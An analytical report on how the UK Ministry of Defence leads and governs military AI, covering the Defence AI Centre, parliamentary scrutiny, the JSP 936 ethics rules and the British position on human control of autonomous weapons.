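# The UK Ministry of Defence's leadership on military AI and the Defence AI Centre

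## Who runs military AI in the Ministry of Defence

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) is the United Kingdom government department that runs defence policy and the armed forces. Its head is the Secretary of State for Defence, or Defence Secretary, who is a cabinet minister. Under the Defence Secretary, the Permanent Secretary leads the civil servants and the Chief of the Defence Staff leads the three armed services. Artificial intelligence (AI) involves the civil servants and all three services. The ministry wants software to keep helicopters flying, pick out objects in satellite images and help commanders find targets, and different people are responsible for each of these uses.

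The ministry's policy on AI dates from 15 June 2022, when Jeremy Quin, the Minister for Defence Procurement, told Parliament that he was publishing a plan to modernise the forces and "secure our military edge" (Quin, *Defence AI Strategy Launch*, 2022). Quin said it was particularly important to get the ethics of military AI right, and the same day he issued a second document, "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible" (the 2022 policy), which contains five ethical principles.

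The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) has a foreword by Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, and sets four objectives. The ministry would make itself "AI ready", mainly through skills, data and computing. It would adopt AI "at pace and scale" for military advantage, strengthen the British companies and universities that work on AI for defence and security, and try to shape AI's development worldwide in favour of security, stability and democratic values. More than 200 AI research and development programmes were already under way in defence.

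### A policy without a single owner

The ministry deliberately divided responsibility for AI, writing in the strategy's overview that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence". Head Office, the central staff, would set policy and targets. The services and other budget-holding organisations would choose and deliver most of the systems. Strategic Command, which then managed functions the services share, such as intelligence, medicine and computing, would make those systems work together. The Chief Information Officer would supply common networks and tools.

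Two bodies had the job of keeping the ministry's AI work coherent. One, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), which the ministry created in 2018, writes the policy on which risks are tolerable, which ethical approach applies and how to settle questions that cross several commands. It does this for the Second Permanent Secretary, the senior civil servant whom the 2022 policy made responsible for AI policy and ethics. Laurence Lee held that post when the strategy came out, and Paul Lincoln held it by March 2024. The post's military counterpart is the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, deputy to the head of the armed forces.

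The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) handles research and technical questions. It began work in April 2022 with staff from Defence Digital (the ministry's computing arm), the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl, its research agency) and the Future Capability Group of Defence Equipment and Support (its purchasing organisation). The centre was to promote AI across defence, provide shared services and expertise so that each command did not have to build its own, and run some projects itself, especially those that cut across the armed services. In *The Defence AI Centre*, a Defence Digital blog post from the summer of 2022, its first chief, Air Commodore David Rowland, described the work as "cohering, guiding, and developing" other people's efforts.

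That wording accurately describes the centre's power. Rowland could advise a command and offer it tools, but the command controlled the budget. Rowland was also an air commodore, a one-star officer in the lowest of the senior ranks, and the centre had to change the habits of people two or three ranks higher.

### "Who is in charge of all of this?"

Members of Parliament asked that question on 19 March 2024, when a sub-committee of the House of Commons Defence Committee, which scrutinises the ministry, held the last hearing of its inquiry into AI capacity and expertise. The witnesses were Lincoln; James Cartlidge, by then Minister for Defence Procurement; and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of Strategic Command.

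In the Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), Emma Lewell-Buck, who was chairing, told witnesses that the inquiry had heard "quite strongly" of a "say-do gap", in which reality did not always match the rhetoric. She said she could see no obvious way to measure what the many bodies and strategies had delivered. She also cited evidence from an air marshal about a lack of leadership or clear direction, and asked whether the DAU, Strategic Command or somebody else was in charge.

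Cartlidge replied that the Defence Secretary was ultimately in charge and that Lincoln was responsible day to day. Lincoln's own answer was less clear. He said the DAU reported to him, while the organisations that delivered military capability came under Lieutenant General Rob Magowan. The chief information officer provided "cross-cutting digital coherence", and the DAU was responsible for coherence across the whole organisation. Lincoln chaired an AI delivery group, but Magowan did most to keep its military side coherent. On this account, at least three people or teams were responsible for coherence. Lincoln mentioned neither the Vice Chief nor the DAIC, although the strategy had made the DAIC jointly responsible for coherence.

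John Spellar, a Labour MP, pointed out that AI was a small part of Lincoln's work and asked who was going round each part of the ministry to find out what AI could do for it. He gave the example of security vetting, which was so slow that it was driving away recruits. He suggested that checking routine applications looked like an ideal job for AI, and asked whether anybody was pushing for this. Lincoln answered that vetting belonged to the Cabinet Office, another department, which he understood would consider AI in a possible future overhaul. This was a fair answer, and it also showed that an obvious use of AI can have nobody pushing for it when the people who suffer from a problem do not control the system that causes it.

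The case for shared ownership is better than this exchange suggests. Cartlidge compared AI to computers, which are everywhere in the armed forces and which nobody would expect one official to own. Copinger-Symes described a balance between "going quickly on your own and going a long way together". Useful military software comes from putting the coder next to the soldier or analyst who will use it, and a team with an urgent problem will always be tempted to buy its own cloud storage and tools. A good deal of that was happening, and he accepted "pockets of excellence" as a reasonable description. But the ministry did not want to pay for the same cloud service "15 or 50,000 times", buy one dataset repeatedly, or field systems that could not exchange data in a fight.

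This explains why the ministry spread out delivery, but not why it also spread out responsibility for the shared cloud, data and standards, which is what the committee had asked about.

Asked whether defence had the resources and skills to keep up, Copinger-Symes said that "the easy answer is no", and that the same was true of the country as a whole. Cartlidge would not claim that the ministry was fully AI-ready. Lincoln reported that the ministry had met 93% of the previous year's milestones under its digital strategy and had put about 40 senior leaders through a learning programme, in which one of the six sessions so far had covered AI. Programme managers would also have to explain to the ministry's approval boards why any of their equipment was not AI-ready. These are all measures of effort, and the witnesses did not answer Lewell-Buck's point that measures of delivery were missing.

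A general election that July interrupted the inquiry. The new Defence Committee, led by Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi and still including Lewell-Buck, took up the subject and published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* as its second report of the 2024–25 session.

### What the Defence AI Centre has produced

The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) is the obvious place to look for evidence that the ministry is acting on what it says about AI. Much of the centre's visible output consists of bringing people together. More than 100 technology companies came to its first industry day in London on 6 March 2023, according to Defence Online (2023). A year later Lincoln told MPs that the DAIC was in contact with about 500 companies and that its last annual AI Fest had drawn 1,000 delegates. Bringing people together was partly the intention. Hugh Woodward took over the centre's headquarters and strategy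 team in April 2023, according to DE&S's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre*. He told the magazine Defence and Security that there had been a sense that Britain needed "a central UK hub to lead the conversation and thinking" on AI for defence.

The centre also does technical work. At an early internal showcase in May 2022, its teams presented projects on uncrewed ground vehicles, language processing and helping drones approach a target covertly. By March 2024, the ministry had published an AI playbook, a catalogue of likely uses. The Ministry of Defence's web page for the centre, *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre*, lists news of AI trials with Australia and the United States under the AUKUS pact and of experiments with robot dogs that look for hidden explosives.

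The centre's most substantial public product is the AI Model Arena, a testing platform announced in November 2025. Suppliers can use it to run their models against military tasks before anyone buys them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, the platform can assess up to 100 models at once and scores them on performance, reliability, robustness and security. Suppliers get feedback, and the best models go forward to fuller testing. The Royal Navy had already tried side-by-side testing with Advai, a British company also involved in the Arena. The centre aimed to have the pilot live by March 2026.

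The arena meets a real need. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, says AI "takes specialist judgment to tell whether it works as intended". It lists the need to make the ministry an "intelligent customer" among the gaps left by recent purchasing reforms.

The centre's effect in the field is harder to establish. In June 2026, four years after the strategy was published, the Chief of the Defence Staff, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, credited experts at Dstl and the DAIC with "laying the foundations" (Knighton, 2026, *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*). His examples of AI in use came from the services: an Air Force project that looks for anomalies in data from combat aircraft; the Army's Project Asgard, which soldiers in Estonia were using to speed up decisions; and a Navy trial ship with autonomous navigation.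 He said even these "remain small scale and to some extent experimental".

A defender of the DAIC can reply that the centre is supposed to enable projects and leave delivery to the services. That may be right, but under this design outsiders can't easily tell whether the centre made those projects possible or whether they would have happened without it.

### Reorganisation, and the search for a chief

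Since 2025 the ministry has reorganised nearly everything surrounding the Defence AI Centre. The government published its Strategic Defence Review, a ten-year plan for the armed forces, on 2 June 2025 and reformed the department alongside it. The reform brought purchasing, science, innovation and support together in a new National Armaments Director Group, led by Rupert Pearce. techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025) reported that a new body within the group, with a budget of £400 million a year, would absorb the future-capability team from Defence Equipment and Support. Strategic Command became the Cyber and Specialist Operations Command.

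The DAIC also moved. DSEI's *Commodore Rachel Singleton MBE*, a page in the London arms fair's September 2025 programme, listed the centre's head under the Cyber and Specialist Operations Command. In November, the ministry described the centre as part of its Digital Function, inside the National Armaments Director Group. The centre's web page still lists its three parent bodies from before the reform.

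Singleton is the most recent head the ministry has named. It did so in its November 2025 announcement of the Model Arena. According to Defence IQ's *Commodore Rachel Singleton MBE*, she worked as a software engineer in telecommunications before joining the Navy in 2002, and later spent two years leading on AI for the British defence staff in Washington. Commodore is the Navy's one-star rank, so the centre's standing in the hierarchy had not risen since Rowland.

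In March 2026 the ministry set out to change that by advertising for a Chief Artificial Intelligence and Data Officer, who would be "the overall Functional leader for AI, Data & Information". The advertisement, *Chief Artificial Intelligence & Data Officer*, could almost be a reply to Lewell-Buck. The new officer would direct the DAIC, set mandatory AI standards, oversee the whole AI portfolio and hold other parts of defence to account for their use of AI. The salary was £185,000, with a bonus of up to £25,000, and applications closed on 29 March. The ministry does not appear to have announced an appointment by December 2026. When it announced a new Chief Digital and Information Officer in August, in *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer*, it discussed who would develop the DAIC but did not mention a chief AI officer.

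Charles Forte retired as the ministry's chief digital and information officer in June after eight years, and Claire Fry stood in until Dan Rodenhurst was due to take over in September. Rodenhurst came from another government post, as director general of UK Defence and Security IT, according to Markson (2026), in *New MoD chief digital and information officer named*. The job involves leading more than 3,000 digital specialists.

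The political leadership changed even faster. On 10 June 2026 John Healey, then Defence Secretary, and four senior colleagues sent all staff an open letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026). It promised a new strategic approach to AI, with each area of defence writing its own action plan in response. Dan Jarvis had replaced Healey by 30 June, when the government published its spending plan for the forces. On 21 July Thomas (2026), in *UK Government makes history with new Defence Secretary*, reported another change of both Prime Minister and Defence Secretary. Wes Streeting had become the third Defence Secretary in six weeks.

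| Office | Holders |
|---|---|
| Defence Secretary | Ben Wallace (at the strategy's launch, 2022); John Healey (until June 2026); Dan Jarvis (June to July 2026); Wes Streeting (since July 2026) |
| Minister for Defence Procurement | Jeremy Quin (in June 2022); James Cartlidge (in March 2024) |
| Second Permanent Secretary | Laurence Lee (in June 2022); Paul Lincoln (in March 2024) |
| Chief of the Defence Staff | Sir Richard Knighton (in June 2026) |
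| National Armaments Director | Rupert Pearce (in August 2026) |
| Chief Digital and Information Officer | Charles Forte (until June 2026); Claire Fry (interim); Dan Rodenhurst (due from September 2026) |
| Head of the DAIC | David Rowland (in 2022); Rachel Singleton (in September and November 2025) |
| Chief AI and Data Officer | Advertised March 2026; no appointment announced |

The five signatories of the June letter were the Defence Secretary, the Chief of the Defence Staff, the National Armaments Director, the Permanent Secretary and the Chief of Defence Nuclear. The Second Permanent Secretary, whom Cartlidge had called responsible day to day, did not sign it.

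Knighton announced his own AI unit the same day. The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or Taskforce RAID, reports directly to him and works on fusing intelligence from many sources, mapping the electromagnetic environment, automating operational planning, and running swarms of drones. It can recruit outside the standard process and spend money without going through several layers of approval. Knighton said he was determined that it should not be "another piece of window dressing".

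I find it hard to read the taskforce, or the advertisement before it, as anything other than a judgement on shared ownership.

These arrangements do not put military AI under a single leader, however. The taskforce answers to the Chief of the Defence Staff, but the ministry said in its August announcement that Rodenhurst's teams, who answer to Pearce, were helping to develop both the taskforce and the DAIC. Filling the vacant post would add another leader with authority over the DAIC.

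### Money and partners

The spending plan, the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), names four sums for AI over the four financial years to 2029–30:

- £100 million for Taskforce RAID, to be spent in sprints of six to nine months;
- £100 million for Project FRONTIER, which provides decision-support software at every level of secrecy, and for related preparation for more powerful AI;
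- £80 million for software that helps land commanders decide faster;
- £20 million for AI that sorts the data from underwater surveillance.

That makes £300 million, about a tenth of one per cent of the £298 billion that the plan covers. The ministry's August announcement gave a lower figure, "over £200 million", which roughly matches the taskforce and FRONTIER alone. Much of defence's AI spending falls outside both figures because it sits inside larger programmes such as the £1.8 billion Digital Targeting Web, which links sensors to weapons. The plan's AI section does not give the AI share of those programmes. The same section includes a promise to develop the DAIC as defence's "enduring centre for AI delivery" but no separate sum for it. Parliament will get a first annual progress report by July 2027.

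The ministry cannot buy everything it needs in Britain. On 24 August 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. British developers can train military systems on battlefield data, and Ukraine gets British research and development in return. On 22 September Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, which covers their forces' ability to work together and the protection of critical infrastructure.

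Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, see a risk in how fast this is happening. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI. They also warn that Britain is deepening its reliance on American technology while some policymakers in Westminster worry about a foreign-controlled "kill switch". The ministry's own plans show this reliance, since one action in the June letter was to work with the US government to get access to the most advanced American models. The government is also backing domestic suppliers. On 2 December 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, named the first two winners of a scheme for British AI companies, which the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) presents as a joint effort with the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence.

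## What the ministry means by responsible AI, and how it checks

The officials and officers who share responsibility for military AI all work under the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Its central claim is that safe and responsible outcomes are "a function of Defence-wide processes" for designing, testing and running systems, rather than of early bans on what can be built. The ministry thought early limits would risk being arbitrary and would soon be out of date.

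The ministry explains this by comparing AI to electricity. People planning a new warship, for example, start by deciding what the ship is for, not by debating whether a ship with electric power can be safe. Engineers deal with the electrical hazards through design, manufacture, use and disposal. The ministry wants to plan AI systems in the same way.

The comparison has some force, since a system's safety depends on how it is built as well as on the idea behind it. But engineers can predict a circuit far better than they can predict software that has learned from data. The ministry concedes that there are "important differences", and it explains the biggest one in its internal rulebook, JSP 936, published as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). With ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that meets it. With machine learning they often can't,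 because nobody wrote the behaviour line by line. Tests can show that such a system worked, but engineers learn much less from them about why it worked or when it will fail.

The policy sets one limit early on by ruling out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". In almost every other area, safety depends on how good the ministry's processes are. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, criticised the policy in a paper titled *Fine words, Few assurances*. The policy alone did little to answer that criticism. It set out principles and listed the responsible officials, but the ministry didn't publish the detailed rules until more than two years later.

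### The five principles

The ministry wrote its principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, after consulting more than 100 experts over 18 months. The ministry applies them to every use of AI, from office software to the battlefield, and they leave existing legal duties in place.

| Principle | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Assess and consider a system's effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life | How much harm a benefit can justify |
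| Responsibility | Establish clearly which humans answer for the system's outcomes, and define how humans control it throughout its life | How much control is enough |
| Understanding | Make sure the relevant people appropriately understand the system and its outputs, and design in the means for them to do so | Who is relevant, and how much understanding is appropriate |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Act in advance to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended bias or harm, both at first release and as the system learns, changes or moves to a new use | How much bias or harm may remain |
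| Reliability | Demonstrate that the system is reliable, robust and secure | What level of performance is acceptable |

The ministry left these gaps on purpose. It expects each team to balance the principles against one another and against military need, and it accepts that the right balance will vary by case. For example, the human-centricity principle covers the targets of military action, whom the ministry says it must treat with respect, and gives priority to human life "while taking account of military necessity". The fourth principle does not cover harms that existing law and ethics already accept, including a great deal of killing in war.

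The principle of understanding has changed most in practice. In JSP 936 the ministry accepts that it may be impossible to explain how a learned system reached a particular decision, and concludes that performance is what matters. Even if an analyst never learns why the software marked a shape as a tank, they can still know how often it was right in tests. Test accuracy is a reasonable substitute for an explanation as long as the tests resemble the operation.

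### From principles to duties

JSP 936 applies to staff throughout defence. Where it has "must", the duty is compulsory; where it has "should", staff have to consider the step and take it as far as they can. Every project needs an ethical risk assessment at the outset, and another whenever a change of scope or output alters the risk. The team combines the likelihood of harm with its impact to give one of five grades, and the grade determines who approves the project:

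- For critical or severe risk, the Second Permanent Secretary approves, or ministers do so by exception.
- Major risk goes to defence-wide oversight, for example the committees that approve military requirements and investments.
- Moderate or minor risk stays with the organisation that runs the project, which can delegate the decision further down.

The grade measures residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and working as intended. Almost any weapon is dangerous without safeguards, so grading the raw risk would put nearly everything in the top grade. But at the start of a project nobody has tested the safeguards, so the team seeking approval has to estimate how well they will work, and an optimistic estimate leads to a lower grade and a more junior approver.

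If a system presents an unacceptable risk, the people running it must halt it safely until they can manage that risk. The executive board of each large defence organisation must also assure the Second Permanent Secretary every year that the organisation has followed the rules, in a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance backed by evidence that an auditor could check. The Second Permanent Secretary is also responsible for AI policy and approves the riskiest projects. Large or ethically risky projects "should" have an independent ethics check, but it is not compulsory.

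The compulsory duties are also somewhat flexible. The cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. Teams can adapt a requirement that does not suit a particular kind of AI, provided they assess and manage the extra risk.

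Each organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), a senior leader who makes sure the organisation has working procedures for AI, trained staff and a way to pass serious concerns upwards. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the UK Ministry of Defence's public report on these officers, lists 17 organisations that had nominated one, from the Army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. The ministry describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". RAISOs submit the annual statements, but they do not build, test or certify systems and are not responsible for putting them into operation.

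### An image-recognition aid, from proposal to use

Suppose Dstl scientists develop software for the Army that finds armoured vehicles in satellite images, so analysts know where to look. Object recognition for intelligence is JSP 936's first example of software within its scope.

At the proposal stage, the team takes legal advice and identifies Dstl's RAISO. It lists everyone the software could affect, including the analysts, the soldiers who rely on them and the civilians living near the vehicles, and then grades the risk. If the grade is moderate because an analyst will check every match, Dstl can approve the project itself, possibly well below board level. Its RAISO is accountable for having a sound approval process but need not sign this approval. The Second Permanent Secretary might learn of the project only through Dstl's annual statement, if at all.

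During development the team must keep three separate sets of data: one to train the software, one for the developers to test it, and one for a separate team to verify it. The development team must also define the conditions in which the software works, such as the type of sensor, the terrain and the weather, then test it at the edges of those conditions and show that it behaves safely beyond them. A model trained on clear pictures of desert may do badly over snow. A rare missile launcher may need to appear more often in the training pictures than it does in reality, or the software will not learn to recognise it.

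When the software passes to the Army, Dstl's RAISO must make sure that the Army has people accountable for it. The Army's RAISO "must understand and accept the risk" of using it. This fits awkwardly with the 2025 description of the role, under which a RAISO is not responsible for assuring individual systems. The officer can accept the risk only by trusting the specialists who tested the software.

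The Army must monitor the software's performance in use, and any product made with the software's help must state that AI was involved. An expert should make extra checks when the output supports an important decision. If engineers retrain the model, they must test its old skills as well as its new ones, since new training can erase old skills. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, said in a written answer of 25 June 2025 that intelligence assessments that draw on AI must meet the same professional standards as any others (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces*, 2025).

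Now suppose someone wants to send the matches straight to a weapon system. The team must reassess the risk, and JSP 936 singles out AI used in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, for special attention. If the new grade is high enough, the case goes to the DAU, and the Second Permanent Secretary or a minister makes the decision.

Cole and Wilkinson describe the kind of failure these checks are meant to prevent. In the Iran war, an algorithm reportedly identified a school as a target for a US strike, allegedly using out-of-date data, and the humans overseeing it failed to catch the error. JSP 936 sets duties that address each part of that failure, but they work only if people carry them out under the pressure of war.

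If Britain uses a foreign model, the RAISO must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and that assessment depends on how much the ally or supplier will reveal. MPs asked Pollard about the introduction of the Grok chatbot to American military networks and what it might mean for joint operations. He replied on 21 January 2026 that how the US department manages technology in its own systems is a matter for the Americans (Parallel Parliament, *Military Intelligence*, 2026).

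### What defence organisations say about themselves

The October 2025 report is the best public evidence on whether any of this happens. The ministry compiled it from the first round of annual statements, in which defence organisations described their own progress. Its main finding is that responsible AI in the ministry is "at a formative stage".

The shortage of qualified people was the most significant problem in all the statements. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Some RAISOs relied on technical experts who helped them on top of their main jobs, and the statements included arguments for dedicated teams, especially in the larger organisations. Staff also needed more consistent contract terms for suppliers, and they were still working out how to turn general policy into instructions for particular systems. A minority of organisations said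 they were not yet using AI.

These admissions are believable because the organisations had little to gain from making them. The favourable findings deserve more caution. The ministry concludes, for example, that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. An organisation can establish this only if it knows what AI it has and employs people who can recognise a weak safeguard, and every organisation was short of such people. The statements are supposed to rest on auditable evidence, but the report contains no account of an audit, no count of systems by risk grade, and no example of a project being stopped.

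Self-reporting of this kind can show that the posts exist, that people are filling in the returns and where they feel under strain, but not that a given system is safe. A second round of statements was due in 2026. Comparing the two rounds would at least show whether the staffing gap had narrowed, but the ministry does not appear to have published a second report by December.

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, Cockburn and Farrow (2026) reached a compatible view by reviewing the requirements in JSP 936 itself. They identified eight areas of difficulty, including how much evidence is enough and how people and AI work together. They regard JSP 936 as a sound foundation that still lacks the methods, guidance and organisational skills to make it work.

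### What outsiders can see

Part 2 of JSP 936 is supposed to supply some of that guidance, including the toolkit for assessing ethical risk. *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards made with Dstl, lists Part 2 as unavailable to the public. Outsiders can therefore find out who approves a "severe" risk but cannot read the guidance on what makes a risk severe. The Defence AI Centre has published a practitioner's handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as a guide to managing risk throughout a system's life. Part 1 was due for review within two years of its November 2024 edition, and no revised version appears to have come out.

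In *Britain's military AI revolution*, an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) lists secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors as reasons to worry about human control. Cole and Wilkinson's call for mandatory testing and more openness is best read as a single demand. The ministry's own rule already formally requires testing, but the ministry can adapt the rule and receives the results. A mandate would therefore add most if teams could not adapt it to avoid testing and someone outside the ministry could see whether they had complied.

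A smaller case shows that the ministry sometimes has little central knowledge of how its staff use AI. On 22 April 2026 Pollard told Parliament that officials may use approved AI tools to help draft policy and legislation, and that they remain responsible for the result (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026). That November, Thomas reported that the ministry, replying to a freedom of information request, said it keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces (*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, 2026).

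This does not necessarily break the rules, because JSP 936 exempts common office tools when the risk from the resulting material is low, though users remain responsible for checking the output. Documents that the rules do cover must include a statement that AI helped produce them, as the foreword to JSP 936 does. But without a central record, head office cannot easily tell how many policy papers should include that statement or how many actually do.

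### Whether clear rules speed adoption

The ministry argues that its rules help rather than slow AI projects, because a team that knows the requirements at the start will find legal or ethical problems before it has spent the money, and suppliers will bid more readily when they know what they have to prove. According to the 2025 report, JSP 936 had given project teams more confidence and made it easier for companies to deal with the ministry. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, agree that effective assurance, meaning structured evidence that a system can be trusted, lets organisations adopt AI quickly. They also find that supply and demand for assurance services are both limited.

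The argument is plausible, but the ministry's report has no figures on whether any project arrived sooner. The checks also cost money. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) state that "Responsible AI is not free" and list things to budget for, including training, skills and technical assurance.

The promise of speed is weakest in contracts. The Defence AI Centre's testing platform, the AI Model Arena, went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. But CSIS points out that a model that tests well can still fail six months into service as conditions change or an enemy adapts. JSP 936 requires continued monitoring of performance, but CSIS finds that this requirement is not yet reflected in concrete contract terms. If a contract leaves out access to the data and the model, the ministry may have to negotiate for it after the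 system is in use.

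## Human control and the UK position on autonomous weapons

The 2022 policy rules out weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", but the ministry interprets that phrase broadly, so the policy rules out fewer weapons than it would under a narrower reading.

The UK Ministry of Defence says human involvement could mean supervising a weapon in real time, or setting its operating limits in advance and then letting it run. Either is enough if it suits the circumstances. A weapon can therefore strike something no human has looked at, as long as the right people decided beforehand what it could attack and where.

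*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (Ministry of Defence, 2024) explains what "context" and "human involvement" mean. Context includes the weapon's purpose, its surroundings, the likely threats and the risks if it does not work as intended. Human involvement means all the points in a system's life at which authorised and qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit what it does. On this account, an engineer who tests a missile and an officer who investigates a strike afterwards both exercise some control over the weapon.

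This differs from having a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each attack. The ministry allows for real-time supervision but doesn't always require it, and warns that it can be "an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance".

The difference between the ministry's position and "meaningful human control" is harder to see. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought that phrase into the debate in 2013. The group wants users to have a predictable weapon, good information about where they are using it, and a chance to judge and intervene in time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also uses the phrase, most recently in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement calling on states to act now to preserve such control. The ministry has adopted it too, writing in 2024 of "meaningful human control, exercised through context-appropriate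 human involvement". But campaigners want a minimum level of control for every attack, while the ministry lets the requirements vary from case to case and considers the total control exercised over the weapon's whole life.

The ministry's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's higher-level intent and choose their own way of achieving it. No weapon in service came close to meeting this definition, so the ministry could deny having autonomous weapons, whatever its existing missiles did. In 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI complained that the definition differed from those of most other governments. The 2022 policy drops this demanding test but offers no formal definition in its place.

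### The case for the British position

Annex C of the policy deals with lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the term that states use in United Nations talks for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Together with the 2024 response, it contains an argument with five steps:

1. Humans must stay responsible for what a weapon does.
2. A weapon without suitable human involvement could not satisfy international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict.
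3. People can exercise enough control by setting a system's limits in advance.
4. States would find it hard to agree on a technical definition of autonomy, and new technology would soon overtake it.
5. Norms of use and existing law are therefore better than a new treaty.

In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee examined this position and agreed that accountability cannot pass to a machine. The ministry replied that it "entirely" agreed. But a government can always name a responsible officer, even one who had no real chance of preventing the harm. The ministry recognises the danger of a "responsibility gap", and its rule is that the designated duty holder should not accept a system unless satisfied that they can control it to a degree that matches the risks. This is a good rule, but it relies on an officer being willing to turn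 down a weapon that the rest of the organisation wants.

The claim about the law is more contested. IHL requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, to keep civilian harm proportionate and to take precautions before attacking. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* argues that distinction and precaution need human judgement. If that judgement must be about the particular attack, a decision made months earlier in a test centre doesn't meet the requirement.

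Some supporters of autonomy would reject the ministry's claim for the opposite reason. Enemark told the Lords committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that these supporters expect autonomous weapons to produce ethically better outcomes than weapons under human control, while their opponents hold that only human moral agency can restrain a weapon. If the supporters are right about the outcomes, a weapon with no human involvement might follow the law better than a tired soldier.

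The ministry's own claim avoids this dispute because it is nearly circular. The ministry treats human involvement as suitable when it is enough to make the weapon's use lawful, so a weapon without suitable involvement would be unlawful. Lawyers still have to work out how much is enough for each weapon, partly through the reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons (the campaign group is named after this article). The Lords committee wanted proof that these reviews could handle weapons that keep learning after deployment, including a threshold for triggering a new review. The ministry answered that a new review would be appropriate if an update materially changed the weapon. It accepted that the process would have to adapt but set no threshold.

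The Lords committee did not reject control through preset limits, but it wanted control at every stage, "particularly" when a weapon selects and attacks targets. The ministry described layers of control, with policy, testing and training before use; targeting procedures, system limits and monitoring during use; and reports and investigations afterwards. These layers are real, but they do different jobs. An investigation can improve later attacks but cannot help the people already hit. If every layer counts as human involvement, a weapon can have a lot of human involvement even when nobody is able to stop a mistaken strike.

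The committee's most practical request was for a definition. It proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. "Partially" autonomous weapons would have some decision-making autonomy in those functions. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, supports the ministry's view that agreement is unlikely, because the task has become politicised and each group defines the terms to suit its interests. Watts still offers a broad working definition, however. The worry that a definition would become obsolete is an even weaker objection, because the committee's wording describes what a weapon does and would still apply if the technology changed.

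The ministry's main reason for refusing was that campaigners and some states, it wrote, tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. It called this a "threat to UK Defence interests" at a time of Russian aggression in Ukraine. It also objected that the committee's wording would cover what a system could do, even if its users had blocked it from doing so. This second objection has some merit, but a state could answer it by defining autonomous weapons broadly and banning only some of them.

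The ministry argues against a treaty on the grounds that international humanitarian law (IHL) already prohibits irresponsible use of any weapon, and that hostile states would exploit new rules to hold back Britain's research while ignoring the rules themselves. The Lords committee wanted a swift international agreement prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with the law. States have added specific rules to the general law before, for blinding lasers. Britain sees some value in writing the rules down and has proposed an authoritative statement of how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, but it has been much less willing to accept new prohibitions.

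### A ship, a searching munition and a targeting network

The ministry gives the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. At that speed a missile covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so one detected 30 kilometres away arrives in under 20 seconds. The ship's defences may have to detect it and open fire faster than a person could react.

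Automatic air defence at sea is the easiest case for the British position. Such systems have existed for decades, and the UK operates one called Phalanx, as POST, Parliament's science and technology office, noted in a briefing on military automation. The targets move fast, and there are usually few civilians nearby. Requiring someone to approve each shot could delay firing long enough for the ship to be sunk. The crew instead exercises human judgement by deciding when the sky is clear enough of friendly and civilian aircraft to switch the system on, and can do so shortly before the attack. The ministry accepts that a city would call for less autonomous action.

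Before launching a munition that flies to an area and searches it, an officer might limit it to a ten-kilometre square, two hours and one kind of target, such as an air-defence radar. These preset limits are a form of control, so they can meet the British test. The munition would also be fully autonomous under the Lords committee's definition, because nobody does anything further after launch.

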